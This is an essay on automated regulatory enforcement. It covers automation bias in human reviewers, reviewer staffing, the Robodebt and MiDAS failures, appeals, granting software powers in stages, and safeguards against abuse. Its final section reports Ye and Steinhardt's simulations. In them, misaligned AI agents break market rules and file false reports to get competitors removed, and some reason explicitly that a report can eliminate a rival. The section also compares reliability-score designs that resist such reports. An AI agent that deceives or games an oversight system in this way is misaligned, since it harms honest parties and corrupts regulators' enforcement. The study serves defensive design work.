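### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

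All these laws assume that a person will notice when the software is wrong, but earlier examples give some reason to doubt it. Citigroup's trader clicked through 711 warnings. Two weeks before its agents broke into another company, OpenAI's on-call staff reviewed an alert and let the test continue.

In his influential paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government software. The available research suggested that people could not do what most of these policies expected. Requiring oversight could also give agencies an excuse to adopt faulty software and blame reviewers for its errors. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that human review works before they rely on it.

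Green wrote before chatbots became common, but later experiments support the concern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

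Experience only partly protects reviewers from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

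Training in AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Those who could consult correct advice from a chatbot scored 85%, while those whose chatbot advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73%.

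The design of the task also affects how well people catch an AI's errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct each error they reported accepted more wrong suggestions, because reporting an error took more work than accepting the suggestion. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

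None of these participants was a regulator deciding whether to restrict a company. Unlike a regulator, the doctors and radiologists could not ask the other side for its account, and the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong. The experiments are therefore better evidence that reviewers follow wrong advice than of how often a regulator's staff would do so.

How much a reviewer helps depends on how accurate the detection already is. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80% of false alarms but also wrongly clears 10% of real breaches. The single detector in the earlier example raised 293 flags, of which 198 were false. This reviewer would release about 158 compliant agents and about 10 in breach, which is a large improvement. With two independent detectors there are only 94 flags, four of them false, so the same reviewer would release three compliant agents and nine in breach.

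Review may still be worthwhile in the second case if wrongful restrictions are very harmful, or if the law requires it. But as the software improves, the reviewer must also improve or have evidence the software lacks. Otherwise, review will mainly let real breaches through.

### How long 293 files take

Reviewers cannot catch much if they have no time to read the files. At 15 minutes per file, reviewing the 293 flags takes about 73 hours. One person doing six hours of careful review a day would need more than 12 working days, so finishing in one day takes 13 reviewers. If the regulator has only two, they can spend about two and a half minutes on each file to finish in a day.

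A second check would reduce this load, as the table shows with the earlier figures.

| Checks that must agree | Flags to review | Hours at 15 minutes each | Reviewers needed to finish in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 293 | 73 | 13 |
| Two with errors correlated at 0.39 | 172 | 43 | 8 |
| Two with independent errors | 94 | 24 | 4 |

The number of reviewers needed also depends on the deadline. If the 293 flags arrive once a week and can wait until the end of the week, three people can review them all. If they arrive together and each needs an answer within an hour, the regulator would need 74 people on duty, most of whom would have no flags to review for the rest of the week. For flags that urgent, it makes more sense for the system to impose a mild limit first and for a person to decide whether to continue it.

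The fifteen-minute figure is an assumption. Checking whether a log file exists may take two minutes, while judging whether a company's risk management was adequate could take days. A regulator should time its reviewers on real files before setting staffing levels, and add time for phoning the provider.

### What makes a human gate real

A person can approve every decision the software makes without exercising any judgement. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that some organisations include a person only as a formality, in a process that was never designed to give weight to that person's judgement. They argue that anyone who relies on a human reviewer should be able to explain why this works. A regulator should therefore be able to show that its reviewers have enough time and information, can reject the software's decisions, and do so when it is wrong.

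Reviewers have enough time if the deadline and staffing let them read each case in full, even in a busy week. If more cases arrive than they can handle, the regulator should postpone the less urgent ones or let the restrictions in them expire. Shortening every review would keep up the number of cases completed but defeat the purpose of having people review them.

The reviewer also needs the evidence behind the flag, such as the original log and the provider's reply, not just a summary by the model that raised it. Manheim and Homewood add that reviewers must understand the system, including how it reacts when conditions change, well enough to recognise a failure.

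Review may work better if reviewers form their own opinion before they see the software's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their answer before showing the AI's. Participants liked these designs less than those that let them accept advice immediately, so a regulator that adopts them should expect complaints from its reviewers.

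A reviewer who can refuse only with a manager's permission has little authority. Refusing should take no more work than approving, given what Beck and colleagues found. If a reviewer has to write a page to reject a flag but only click to confirm it, the regulator should require a short reason for both. The French arrangement goes further by placing the reviewer outside the authority that wants the information. That is probably too slow and expensive for routine flags, but reasonable for withdrawing a model.

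The easiest sign to measure is how often reviewers reject the software's flags. The right rejection rate depends on the detector's precision. With the single detector, 68% of flags are false, so a perfect reviewer would reject 68%. If the reviewers reject only 5%, or about 15 flags, they must confirm at least 183 false alarms. With two independent detectors, a perfect reviewer would reject about 4%, so a rate of 5% would be no cause for concern.

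Reviewers may reject a plausible share of flags but still reject the wrong ones. To check for this, the regulator can have a second person review a random tenth of the files without knowing the first decision. For 293 flags, that is about 29 files, or seven hours of work.

The regulator can also slip files with known answers into the queue. Suppose 20 of these are false alarms. A reviewer who recognises 80% of false alarms would reject ten or fewer of the 20 only about three times in a thousand, so a score that low is strong evidence of a problem. The test files have to look like ordinary ones, and the regulator must remove them before anyone acts on the reviewer's decisions.

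## Who answers for a wrong automated decision, and how it is put right

Even careful reviewers confirm some false alarms, so a regulator also needs a way to undo wrong decisions and compensate the people harmed by them. Australia and the US state of Michigan both had to do this after their software wrongly flagged benefit claimants for taking money they were not owed. Each government stopped using the software within a few years, but correcting its mistakes took more than ten years.

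### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system, soon known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The system spread the tax figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two didn't match, the department asked the person to explain, and if they could not, it demanded the money back.

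Suppose a waiter earns A$26,000 in six months, loses the job, and then receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the next six months, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over the year, the earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the system calculates an overpayment of A$500 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$6,500 in all, even though the waiter owes nothing.

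According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Every debt based on averaging alone lacked a legal basis, but nobody knows how many of these people owed nothing. The figure quoted at the time was 20%, the share of cases that ended without a debt after the person had contacted the department. Glenn (2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, objected in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* to calling this an error rate, because the old manual process had cleared a similar share of cases. A better objection is that the 20% left out people who never replied and were given an averaged debt by default.

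The government promised to refund the money, and in June 2021 the court approved a class action settlement under which the government paid another A$112 million. At the time, the judge saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry, later released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a claim of *misfeasance in public office*, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully and would probably cause harm, or were reckless about both. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the court replaced the first settlement in June 2026 with one worth up to A$548.5 million more. The last payments are expected in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. The government had expected the package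 that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion in five years.

Few individuals have faced consequences. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people referred by the Royal Commission. It cleared four and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading another department during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017 (NACC, 2026). The commission did not refer either official to prosecutors, because criminal courts could not admit their key statements and the remaining evidence was too weak (NACC, *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report*, 2026). Witnesses had to answer the commission's questions, and in return prosecutors may not use the answers against them (Monash Lens, *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*).

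### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Under state law, claimants committed fraud only if they intentionally misled the agency. When an employer's records did not match a claimant's, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and gave them ten days to answer. It treated a failure to answer, or certain multiple-choice answers, as proof of fraud. Many of these claimants had stopped claiming benefits long before and no longer checked their accounts.

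The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal case, alleged that MiDAS also spread a quarter's earnings evenly over its weeks, the same mistake Robodebt made over a longer period. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

The error rate usually quoted for MiDAS, 93%, comes from an early review of about 22,000 fraud findings that the software had made alone. A fuller review, which the agency finished in 2017, covered 62,784 findings, of which about 44,000 (70%) were wrong. The error rate was 85% for the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and 44% for the 22,589 in which a person had played some part.

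The agency stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. Claimants who also wanted damages first had to establish in court that they could sue. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the six-month deadline for notifying the state ran from when the state took people's money, not from when it sent them the notices. In 2022, it ruled that they could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a court approved the settlement in early 2024.

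### What a person would have caught

Each system made errors of law, data and oversight, and a human gate deals with these very differently.

| Error | Robodebt | MiDAS | What a person checking each file could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The law required actual fortnightly income, not an average | The law required intent, which a mismatch does not prove | Little, if told to apply the same rule |
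| Data | The tax figure did not show when someone earned the money | Claimants missed the questions | Ask the employer or phone the claimant |
| Oversight | The department carried on after tribunals had rejected averaging | The agency let the software decide alone for almost two years | Report a pattern, but not stop the system |

A lack of human involvement only partly explains Robodebt's failure. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* said the Royal Commission's message was basically that "there should have been a human in the loop". But for the first year, as Glenn describes, staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 cases and carried out the same unlawful policy. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, who could have stopped it, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. By March 2015, the proposal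 for Cabinet left out any mention of averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary.

A human check before each decision took effect could have caught many of the data errors, if the reviewer could get a payslip. Compliance officers used to get this evidence from employers, using the department's legal powers. Under Robodebt, claimants had to find it themselves or face a debt and possibly an automatic 10% penalty, according to a passage of the Royal Commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reposted. Under the old process, the department investigated about 20,000 cases a year, and it planned 783,000 for 2016–17. If a proper check took two hours, that many would need nearly 1,200 full-time reviewers, and Robodebt was cheap largely because it left these checks out.

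The institutions that should have corrected the department did not stop it either. Tribunals rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the department kept using it. In a 2017 report, the Ombudsman was satisfied that the debts were accurate based on the information the department had, but the Royal Commission later found that deception had shaped that report. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists the Ombudsman and the tribunal among four checks that had not hindered the scheme.

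In Michigan, 44% of the fraud findings that people had handled were wrong, about half the error rate of the others. The agency may have given its staff different kinds of cases, so this comparison does not measure the effect of human involvement. But 44% is still far too high for accusations of fraud. A reviewer who followed the rule that silence means fraud would have upheld these wrong accusations. Requiring reviewers to point to evidence of intent would probably have cleared most of the claimants.

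### Whose decision it is

A person can appeal against a decision only if, in law, somebody made one. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered a computer-generated letter that seemed to excuse a taxpayer from paying some interest. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding, so the tax office could still claim the interest. The same reasoning could leave someone unable to appeal against an automated penalty. A legislature can prevent this with one sentence that attributes automated decisions to an official. Australia's social security law already treats a decision by an authorised computer program as the department head's own.

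*The responsibility gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, is the best-known argument that automation can leave nobody responsible. People are fairly held responsible for what they can foresee and control, but a machine that keeps learning may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could, so it seems unfair to blame either. In a regulator's office, the programmer could say the tool was general-purpose, the vendor could say it did not choose the case, and the official could say nobody showed them the file.

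The argument for holding the authority responsible is that it chose to use the system, gave it powers and could have switched it off. It can be liable for an error it didn't foresee, just as an employer can be liable for a delivery driver's crash. The Federal Court of Australia reasoned similarly in 2026. Proving what individual officials had known would have been difficult, but making the government liable for their actions would have been "smooth sailing", because they were doing their jobs and ministers had approved the programme.

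I think this reply is right about who should pay, but compensation paid from public money does less to make officials careful. Unpredictable software also can't explain why so few people were held responsible for Robodebt, because its calculation was simple division. The two findings of corrupt conduct were for misleading others, not for using income averaging. A regulator should therefore name an official to approve each rule before the software applies it, state the rule's legal basis in writing, and approve the rule again whenever it changes.

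### Reasons and proof

The authority that made the decision must also give its reasons. In a useful notice, the department would explain that it had assumed earnings of A$1,000 in the fortnight ending 3 March because it had divided the annual figure by 26. The waiter could then reply that the job had ended in December. If the notice said only "Our system found a discrepancy", the waiter would not know what to dispute. The department's early letters did not explain the averaging clearly, and many people who complained to the Ombudsman had not realised it would happen.

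The burden of proof should stay with whoever alleges that a rule was broken. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia called it fundamental that a state must have a proper legal basis for a debt before it demands payment. Robodebt and MiDAS both reversed the burden by treating a failure to reply as an admission.

Silence is evidence of a breach only if providers in breach are more likely to stay silent than compliant ones. In the running example, one detector raises 293 flags, of which 198 are false. Suppose that half of the compliant providers and half of those in breach miss the deadline for replying. If the regulator penalises everyone who is silent, it will penalise about 147 providers, of which 99 did nothing wrong. The proportion of false flags is the same as before, so waiting for a reply has added no information. The regulator would need to contact the silent providers another way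 or look for other evidence.

### Who pays, and what the vendor owes

A refund returns what the government took, but it doesn't compensate for a missed rent payment or an illness. The 2026 settlement offers A$1,750 to most people who had money taken, without further proof, and A$1,000 to others who can show a loss. People can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may award up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Relatives can also claim if they became psychiatrically ill after a death that a Robodebt contributed to. People who sent in payslips after the first letter, and so never had a debt calculated from averaged income, get nothing for the worry and effort.

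Claimants had to register for the new settlement, and about 125,000 did (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). That is at most 29% of the people with unlawful debts. One objector had warned that vulnerable people would not realise they had to register, because the 2021 settlement had not required it. A regulator that knows whom it wrongly penalised should pay them without waiting for a claim, at least for the losses it can calculate itself.

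Buying the system from a company should not change whom the injured person can turn to. The claimants in *Cahoo* sued contractors that had worked on MiDAS as well as state officials, but the $20 million came from the state. It makes sense for the authority to pay first and then recover the money from the vendor if the software did not do what the contract required. If the vendor built exactly what the authority ordered, such as an unlawful averaging rule, the authority should bear the cost alone.

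The contract also has to give the authority enough access to find the error. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) describes COMPAS, a private company's program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In its audits, the company checked overall accuracy, which was about the same for black and white defendants, but missed that the program tended to rate black defendants' risk too high and white defendants' risk too low. An authority that relied on such an audit would have missed this bias, so it needs the right to run its own tests.

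### What it takes to contest a decision

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed some of this in Recommendation 2024-5, *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (December 2024). The recommendation is for agencies that use software to find and investigate breaches. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations on similar points.

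| What the person needs | ACUS | Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that software was involved | In the notice of the action, if the software gave a meaningful basis for it | On the department's website |
| Evidence to check | The sources and nature of the data, on the agency's website | Rules and algorithms, open to independent experts |
| A log of the decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
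| A pause in the penalty during a dispute | Not mentioned | Yes for debts, unless a law expressly allows recovery |
| Correction of similar cases | Only a general reference to corrective action | Officials bring important tribunal rulings to senior staff |

ACUS's version of the notice is better, because few people who receive a penalty will look for a web page about automation. But its definition of an algorithmic tool leaves out "basic scientific or computing tools", and an agency might argue that this exclusion covers dividing an annual income by 26. Whether an agency must give notice should depend on how the software affects people, not on how advanced it is.

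General information about the data isn't enough to contest a particular decision either. The waiter needs the actual figure, the dates the employer gave and the calculation. A provider whose agent is flagged needs the time of the action, the record that triggered the flag and the provision the agent allegedly broke.

The system may have changed by the time anyone appeals, so the log should record the version of the rule, the data as it stood at the time, the result, the action taken and the name of anyone who approved it. If a language model flagged the case, the log should also include the model's version, its full instructions and the text it was given, because a newer version might give a different answer and nobody could then tell why the regulator acted. With these records, the authority can repeat the original check and then run the case again under a corrected rule.

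Pausing the penalty during an appeal protects people who go on to win but could not have coped with the penalty while they waited. The authority loses little if the person can still pay later. A dishonest company could appeal only to delay payment, but charging interest on fines upheld on appeal would remove most of the benefit.

The greatest weakness of ordinary appeals is that each one corrects a single case. Tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging, but the department kept using it on everyone else. Karanicolas recounts that when software cut home care for housebound patients in Arkansas and Idaho, their complaints had no effect until legal organisations sued. If an appeal succeeds because the rule or the detector was wrong, the authority should have to search its log for every decision that used the same version of it, pause those penalties and correct them without waiting for more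 appeals.

Recommendation 2024-5 has never been binding. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the executive orders it cited, and the White House budget office issued new memos in April. The Regulatory Review's *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement*, an essay by ACUS's deputy research director, still recommends it and argues that it fits the new policy, which also promises safeguards for civil rights and privacy. Agencies can still use the recommendation as advice, but someone who receives an unexplained penalty cannot rely on it alone in court.

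### How often appeals succeed

Online platforms provide the most figures on appeals, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report how many of their decisions they reverse. The European Commission has reported that users contested about 165 million moderation decisions from 2024 onwards, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. These figures combine decisions by software and by people, so the reversal rate for automated decisions alone may differ.

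That 30% can differ from the error rate across all decisions, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose a platform makes 10,000 decisions and 500 of them (5%) are wrong. If 40% of the wrongly treated users appeal, along with 5% of everyone else, the platform receives 200 justified appeals and 475 unjustified ones. Reviewers who decide them all correctly will reverse 200 of 675, or about 30%. If both groups were equally likely to appeal and reviewers still decided correctly, a 30% reversal rate would mean that about 30% of all decisions were wrong.

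A high reversal rate can overstate how often an automated system is wrong, because reviewers also make mistakes and a platform may restore a post after the user supplies new information or its policy changes. A low rate can also be misleading. If appealing is difficult, or the same model decides the appeal, few decisions will be reversed even if many are wrong.

The Act separately requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. A reliable indicator requires checking a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody contested. Michigan's 85% is much better evidence than an appeal rate, because the agency reviewed the findings whether or not the claimant had complained. A regulator should review a random sample of its own decisions every month and publish the result next to its reversal rate.

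### When the penalised party is an AI provider

A large AI provider can defend itself far better than an individual can, because it has lawyers, engineers and its own logs, and it often knows more about the system than the regulator does. Regulators can therefore reasonably require providers to keep records and produce them quickly, and fine those that refuse. The fine should punish only the refusal, and the regulator still has to prove the original breach. A two-person company, however, may need as much help with the procedure as an individual would.

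Providers should get the evidence against them, but perhaps not every detail of the detector. A provider that has the exact test could train its system to pass it, and the file may contain another company's secrets. The regulator can avoid most of these problems by giving full access to an independent expert or the provider's outside lawyers instead, as the EU's procedure for fines does.

Pausing the penalty during an appeal works for fines but not always for restrictions. If the regulator has blocked an agent that appears to be copying hospital records, letting it resume during the appeal would defeat the purpose of the block. The provider should instead get a fast hearing, and the restriction should continue only if the evidence still passes the act-or-wait test.

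Compensation is harder to settle, since one wrongful stop could cost a provider and its customers millions. Making the regulator pay would give it a reason to avoid false alarms. In the earlier example, the regulator would owe 3.96 million for stopping every flagged agent but only 0.79 million for limiting them, so it would choose the limit.

But a regulator that pays for its mistakes and earns nothing from the harm it prevents may become too timid. With two independent detectors, full stops would prevent 2.7 million of harm and lead to 80,000 in compensation, but only the 80,000 would appear in the regulator's budget. A compromise would be to use a separate public fund to cover direct losses, including those of customers such as the clinics that rely on a scheduling agent, and to publish how much the regulator's mistakes have cost the fund.

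## Testing the system before it gets powers, and guarding it against abuse

A regulator can avoid some wrongful stops by withholding powers from its software until tests show it would use them correctly. It can grant the powers in stages and take them back if the results get worse. Besides ordinary errors, the regulator has to consider that competitors, providers and even its own staff may try to misuse the system.

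### Four stages of authority

In *silent running*, the system flags real cases but nobody acts on its flags, and inspectors decide the same cases without seeing them. Hospitals test software this way. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a service in the UK's National Health Service ran an AI on chest X-rays, hid its findings from doctors and compared the results afterwards. If inspectors saw the flags, their agreement with the system might only show that they rely on it too much, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out.

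The system can then send warnings, and later impose interim measures that expire. In the last stage, it can impose final penalties, but only for breaking the simplest rules, such as a registration deadline, and only where the law lets software decide.

| Stage | What the system may do | What to measure | When to withhold or withdraw powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Record flags | Precision, missed breaches, flags per week | It misses too many breaches or raises more flags than staff can review |
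| Warnings only | Send warnings | Share of warnings that providers disprove, share of breaches that end | Too many warnings are wrong, or warned providers improve no more than others |
| Interim measures | Impose limits that expire | Precision, losses from wrongful limits, time until review | Precision falls below the act-or-wait threshold, or reviews are late |
| Final penalties | Penalise breaches of rules that leave nothing to interpret | Errors in a monthly random sample, successful appeals | Errors exceed the permitted rate, or one fault affects many cases |

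The regulator can't learn how providers will respond to warnings while the system runs silently, so it has to measure that once warnings begin. It could delay the warning in a random tenth of minor cases and see how many of those providers stop the violation before being warned.

Before granting the system a power, the regulator should set the conditions for withdrawing it. In the earlier example, precision fell from 78% to 32% as breaches became rarer. Stopping agents completely required 40% precision, so a regulator that had granted that power should then have withdrawn it. The system could still have imposed the milder limit, which required only 13%.

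At the last stage, the regulator could check 100 random decisions a month and suspend the power if it finds four or more errors. If the true error rate is 1%, the check will trigger a suspension by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 5%, the first monthly check has a 74% chance of triggering one.

Medicine offers few standards to copy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites a finding that no formal guidance exists for silent trials. It also found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change and retire their models.

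### What 300 correct decisions prove

Suppose inspectors check 300 of the system's decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be smaller at any higher rate. The regulator can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero.

Inspectors can estimate this upper limit on the error rate by dividing three by the number of decisions they checked, provided they found no errors. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 error-free decisions. If the inspectors find one error, they need about 470 decisions instead of 300 to support the 1% limit.

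The regulator has to choose the 300 cases in advance. If it waits for 300 correct decisions in a row, a system with a 2% error rate will eventually pass, after about 21,000 decisions on average. The cases should also be a random sample of those the new power would cover. Checking 300 cases from one provider's logs would reveal little about the system's accuracy with other providers.

The regulator should measure wrong flags and missed breaches separately, because even a 1% overall error rate can be meaningless. If 1% of systems are in breach, software that never flags anything is wrong about only 1% of them. A random sample of 300 systems would then contain only about three in breach, and a detector that misses half of all breaches would have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. The regulator needs to test the detector on many more known breaches, including some that it creates for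 the test.

Some powers can be justified at a higher error rate. The two detectors with correlated errors raised 172 flags, of which 92 were right. If those flags are typical, the regulator can be 95% confident that precision is above about 47%, which is enough to justify the full stop in the earlier example. Final penalties need a stricter standard because waiting for a person to confirm a fine does little harm.

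The count restarts when the model or a rule changes, because the 300 decisions are evidence only about the old version. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering new validation after changes to a medical system's model, prompts, instructions, knowledge sources or permissions. If inspectors can check 100 cases a month and the vendor replaces the model every two months, no version will reach 300. The contract should therefore let the regulator keep a fixed version.

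Running the new version on the old cases is a useful first test because it quickly shows which answers have changed. But it can't replace testing on a new sample, because the developers may have adjusted the software to the old cases, and if the rule has changed, some of the old answers are now wrong.

### Speed cameras and farm satellites

No regulator appears to have given software powers over AI systems in stages like these. The closest examples come from road safety and farming.

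The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 645* (2023) lets six cities use speed cameras, but for the first 60 days they can send only warnings. Each street added later has its own 60-day warning period. After that, fines range from $50 for driving 11 mph over the limit to $500 for driving at 100 mph or more, though a vehicle's first offence at 11 to 15 mph over the limit still brings only a warning. Feder's *LA Just Powered Up Speed Cameras* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Los Angeles had its first 25 cameras in the warning period and planned 125 in all.

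An earlier trial in California shows why a regulator should count flags before it acts on them. Four cameras recorded 100,000 violations in ten days, and officials were so overwhelmed that they postponed the start of the programme (Hurd, 2026, *4 Cameras, 10 Days, 100,000 Violations*). By law, the city decides whether to issue each notice. If an employee spent 30 seconds on each violation, reviewing 10,000 a day would take 83 hours, or the work of 14 people. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*. In their economic model, partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence, and when human review is scarce, the false positive rate matters as much as the amount of detection.

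The law also takes powers away. A city must switch off a camera after 18 months unless it meets one of three conditions:

- The *85th percentile speed*, which 85% of vehicles do not exceed, has fallen.
- The number of vehicles at least 10 mph over the limit has fallen by 20%.
- The number of drivers with two or more violations there has fallen by 20%.

Cities can avoid this deadline by adding features that slow traffic, such as speed humps. The whole programme ends in 2032 at the latest.

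This is a good model for ending powers that do not work, but the conditions are weak. A camera needs to meet only one of them, and the first has no minimum, so a fall of 0.1 mph would be enough. The conditions also measure whether drivers slow down, not whether the notices are correct. Cities must eventually report how many notices reviewers dismissed, but no dismissal rate automatically switches a camera off. The warning period ends on a set date, whatever the error rate.

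The EU's automated farm checks include a better test of accuracy. Farmers receive payments for using land in specified ways, and software judges from satellite images whether they do. In Ireland, it assesses about 1.1 million parcels of land, according to the Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine's *Area Monitoring System (AMS)* (2021), a web page since updated. A green flag means the parcel complies, yellow means the result is inconclusive, and red means the farmer may lose money.

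Ireland expanded the checks in stages. An earlier version of the Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine's page *Area Monitoring System (AMS)* describes a plan to begin with a single scheme in 2021. The system covered four schemes in 2023 and all area-based schemes from 2024. It also warns farmers before penalising them. The Irish Farmers Journal's *Satellite check notifications begin for tillage schemes* quotes the minister as saying that farmers could correct a flagged claim without penalty.

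*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1172* (2022) required each country to test its system every year. Inspectors had to visit a representative sample of parcels, or study images good enough to settle each case, and measure how many hectares had received a wrong decision. They also had to trace the source of the errors, and the country had to propose remedies. The sample included parcels that the system had not flagged, so the test could find missed breaches as well as false alarms.

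The regulation also allowed milder penalties for breaches that satellites detected. For an unintentional breach of environmental and other standards, the minimum cut in a farmer's payments was 0.5% instead of 1%. This fits the deterrence condition, because half the penalty deters just as well if the chance of detection doubles.

In January 2026, the European Commission narrowed the yearly test to conditions that countries can monitor remotely, mainly by satellite (*Commission delivers further CAP simplification*, 2026). The narrower test requires fewer farm visits and still checks the software on the questions it answers, but it no longer measures how many breaches occur of conditions that satellites can't see.

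### When agents report their rivals

A regulator such as the EU's AI Office also depends on reports from outsiders. If a report alone can lead to a restriction, a company or its AI agent can use reports to harm a competitor.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated markets:

- **Advertising.** Between 16 and 64 agents wrote social media posts for their products, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourites.
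- **Chatbots.** Between 16 and 64 agents competed in pairs to answer users' questions, and five simulated users chose the winner.
- **Fishing.** Between 4 and 20 agents caught fish from one lake. The fish multiplied between rounds, but the fishery collapsed if too few remained.

Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds. The agents received written rules adapted from real policies, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and could report each other for breaking them. At first, any reported agent was removed and earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

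Half of the agents were badly behaved. In one version, the researchers trained them on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with the markets. Earlier research had shown that such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. In three other versions, the researchers used prompts that ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to abuse the reporting system.

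The badly trained agents broke the rules more often than the others, even though their prompts told them to follow the rules. They also filed many false reports in the advertising and chatbot markets, although they hadn't been trained or told to do so. Some of them wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor, but no well-behaved agent wrote this. Because of the false reports, the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as badly behaved ones. The pattern was the same when the researchers used a different model.

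In the fishing market, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that self-interest explains this too, because an agent that fishes gains most from removing those that overfish, whereas an advertiser gains from removing any competitor. Agents instructed to win at all costs were less selective, and their false reports removed most of the agents in that market within three rounds.

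The result on false reports is a little less striking for two reasons. First, all agents in the chatbot market were reminded to think about their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a rule they should report, which may have given some of them the idea of filing false reports. Second, a language model decided which reports were false, and it missed some violations that a more expensive model found, so some of the "false" reports may have been accurate.

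### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five designs. The simplest removes anyone reported. A more careful design has a small language model check the target's recent actions and removes the target only if the model finds a clear violation. But an agent whose report fails this check is not penalized and can file another in the next round. A third design therefore removes the reporter if the report fails the check. This deters false reports, but it also removes honest agents that make a mistake or whose correct report the model wrongly rejects.

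The other two designs give each agent a reliability score based on its earlier reports. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the target, and the checker examines the target only when the total reaches two-thirds. A new agent starts with a score of two-thirds, so its first report triggers a check. Agents that file false reports stay in the market but gradually lose influence.

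Let *v* be the number of an agent's reports that the checker confirmed and *f* the number it rejected. With equal weighting, reliability is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

An agent can exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones. In the escalating design, each false report therefore costs more than the last:

reliability = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* × *f*(*f* + 1)/2),

where *k* is a penalty factor. The term *f*(*f* + 1)/2 is the sum 1 + 2 + … + *f*, so the third false report counts three times as much as the first.

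After three true and three false reports, an agent has a reliability of 5 / 9, or 0.56, under equal weighting. In the escalating design with a penalty factor of 3, its reliability is 5 / (6 + 3 × 6) = 5 / 24, or 0.21. One more report from this agent would not trigger a check by itself.

| True and false reports so far | Equal weighting | Escalating, *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 true, 1 false | 0.60 | 0.43 |
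| 3 true, 3 false | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 10 true, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.07 |

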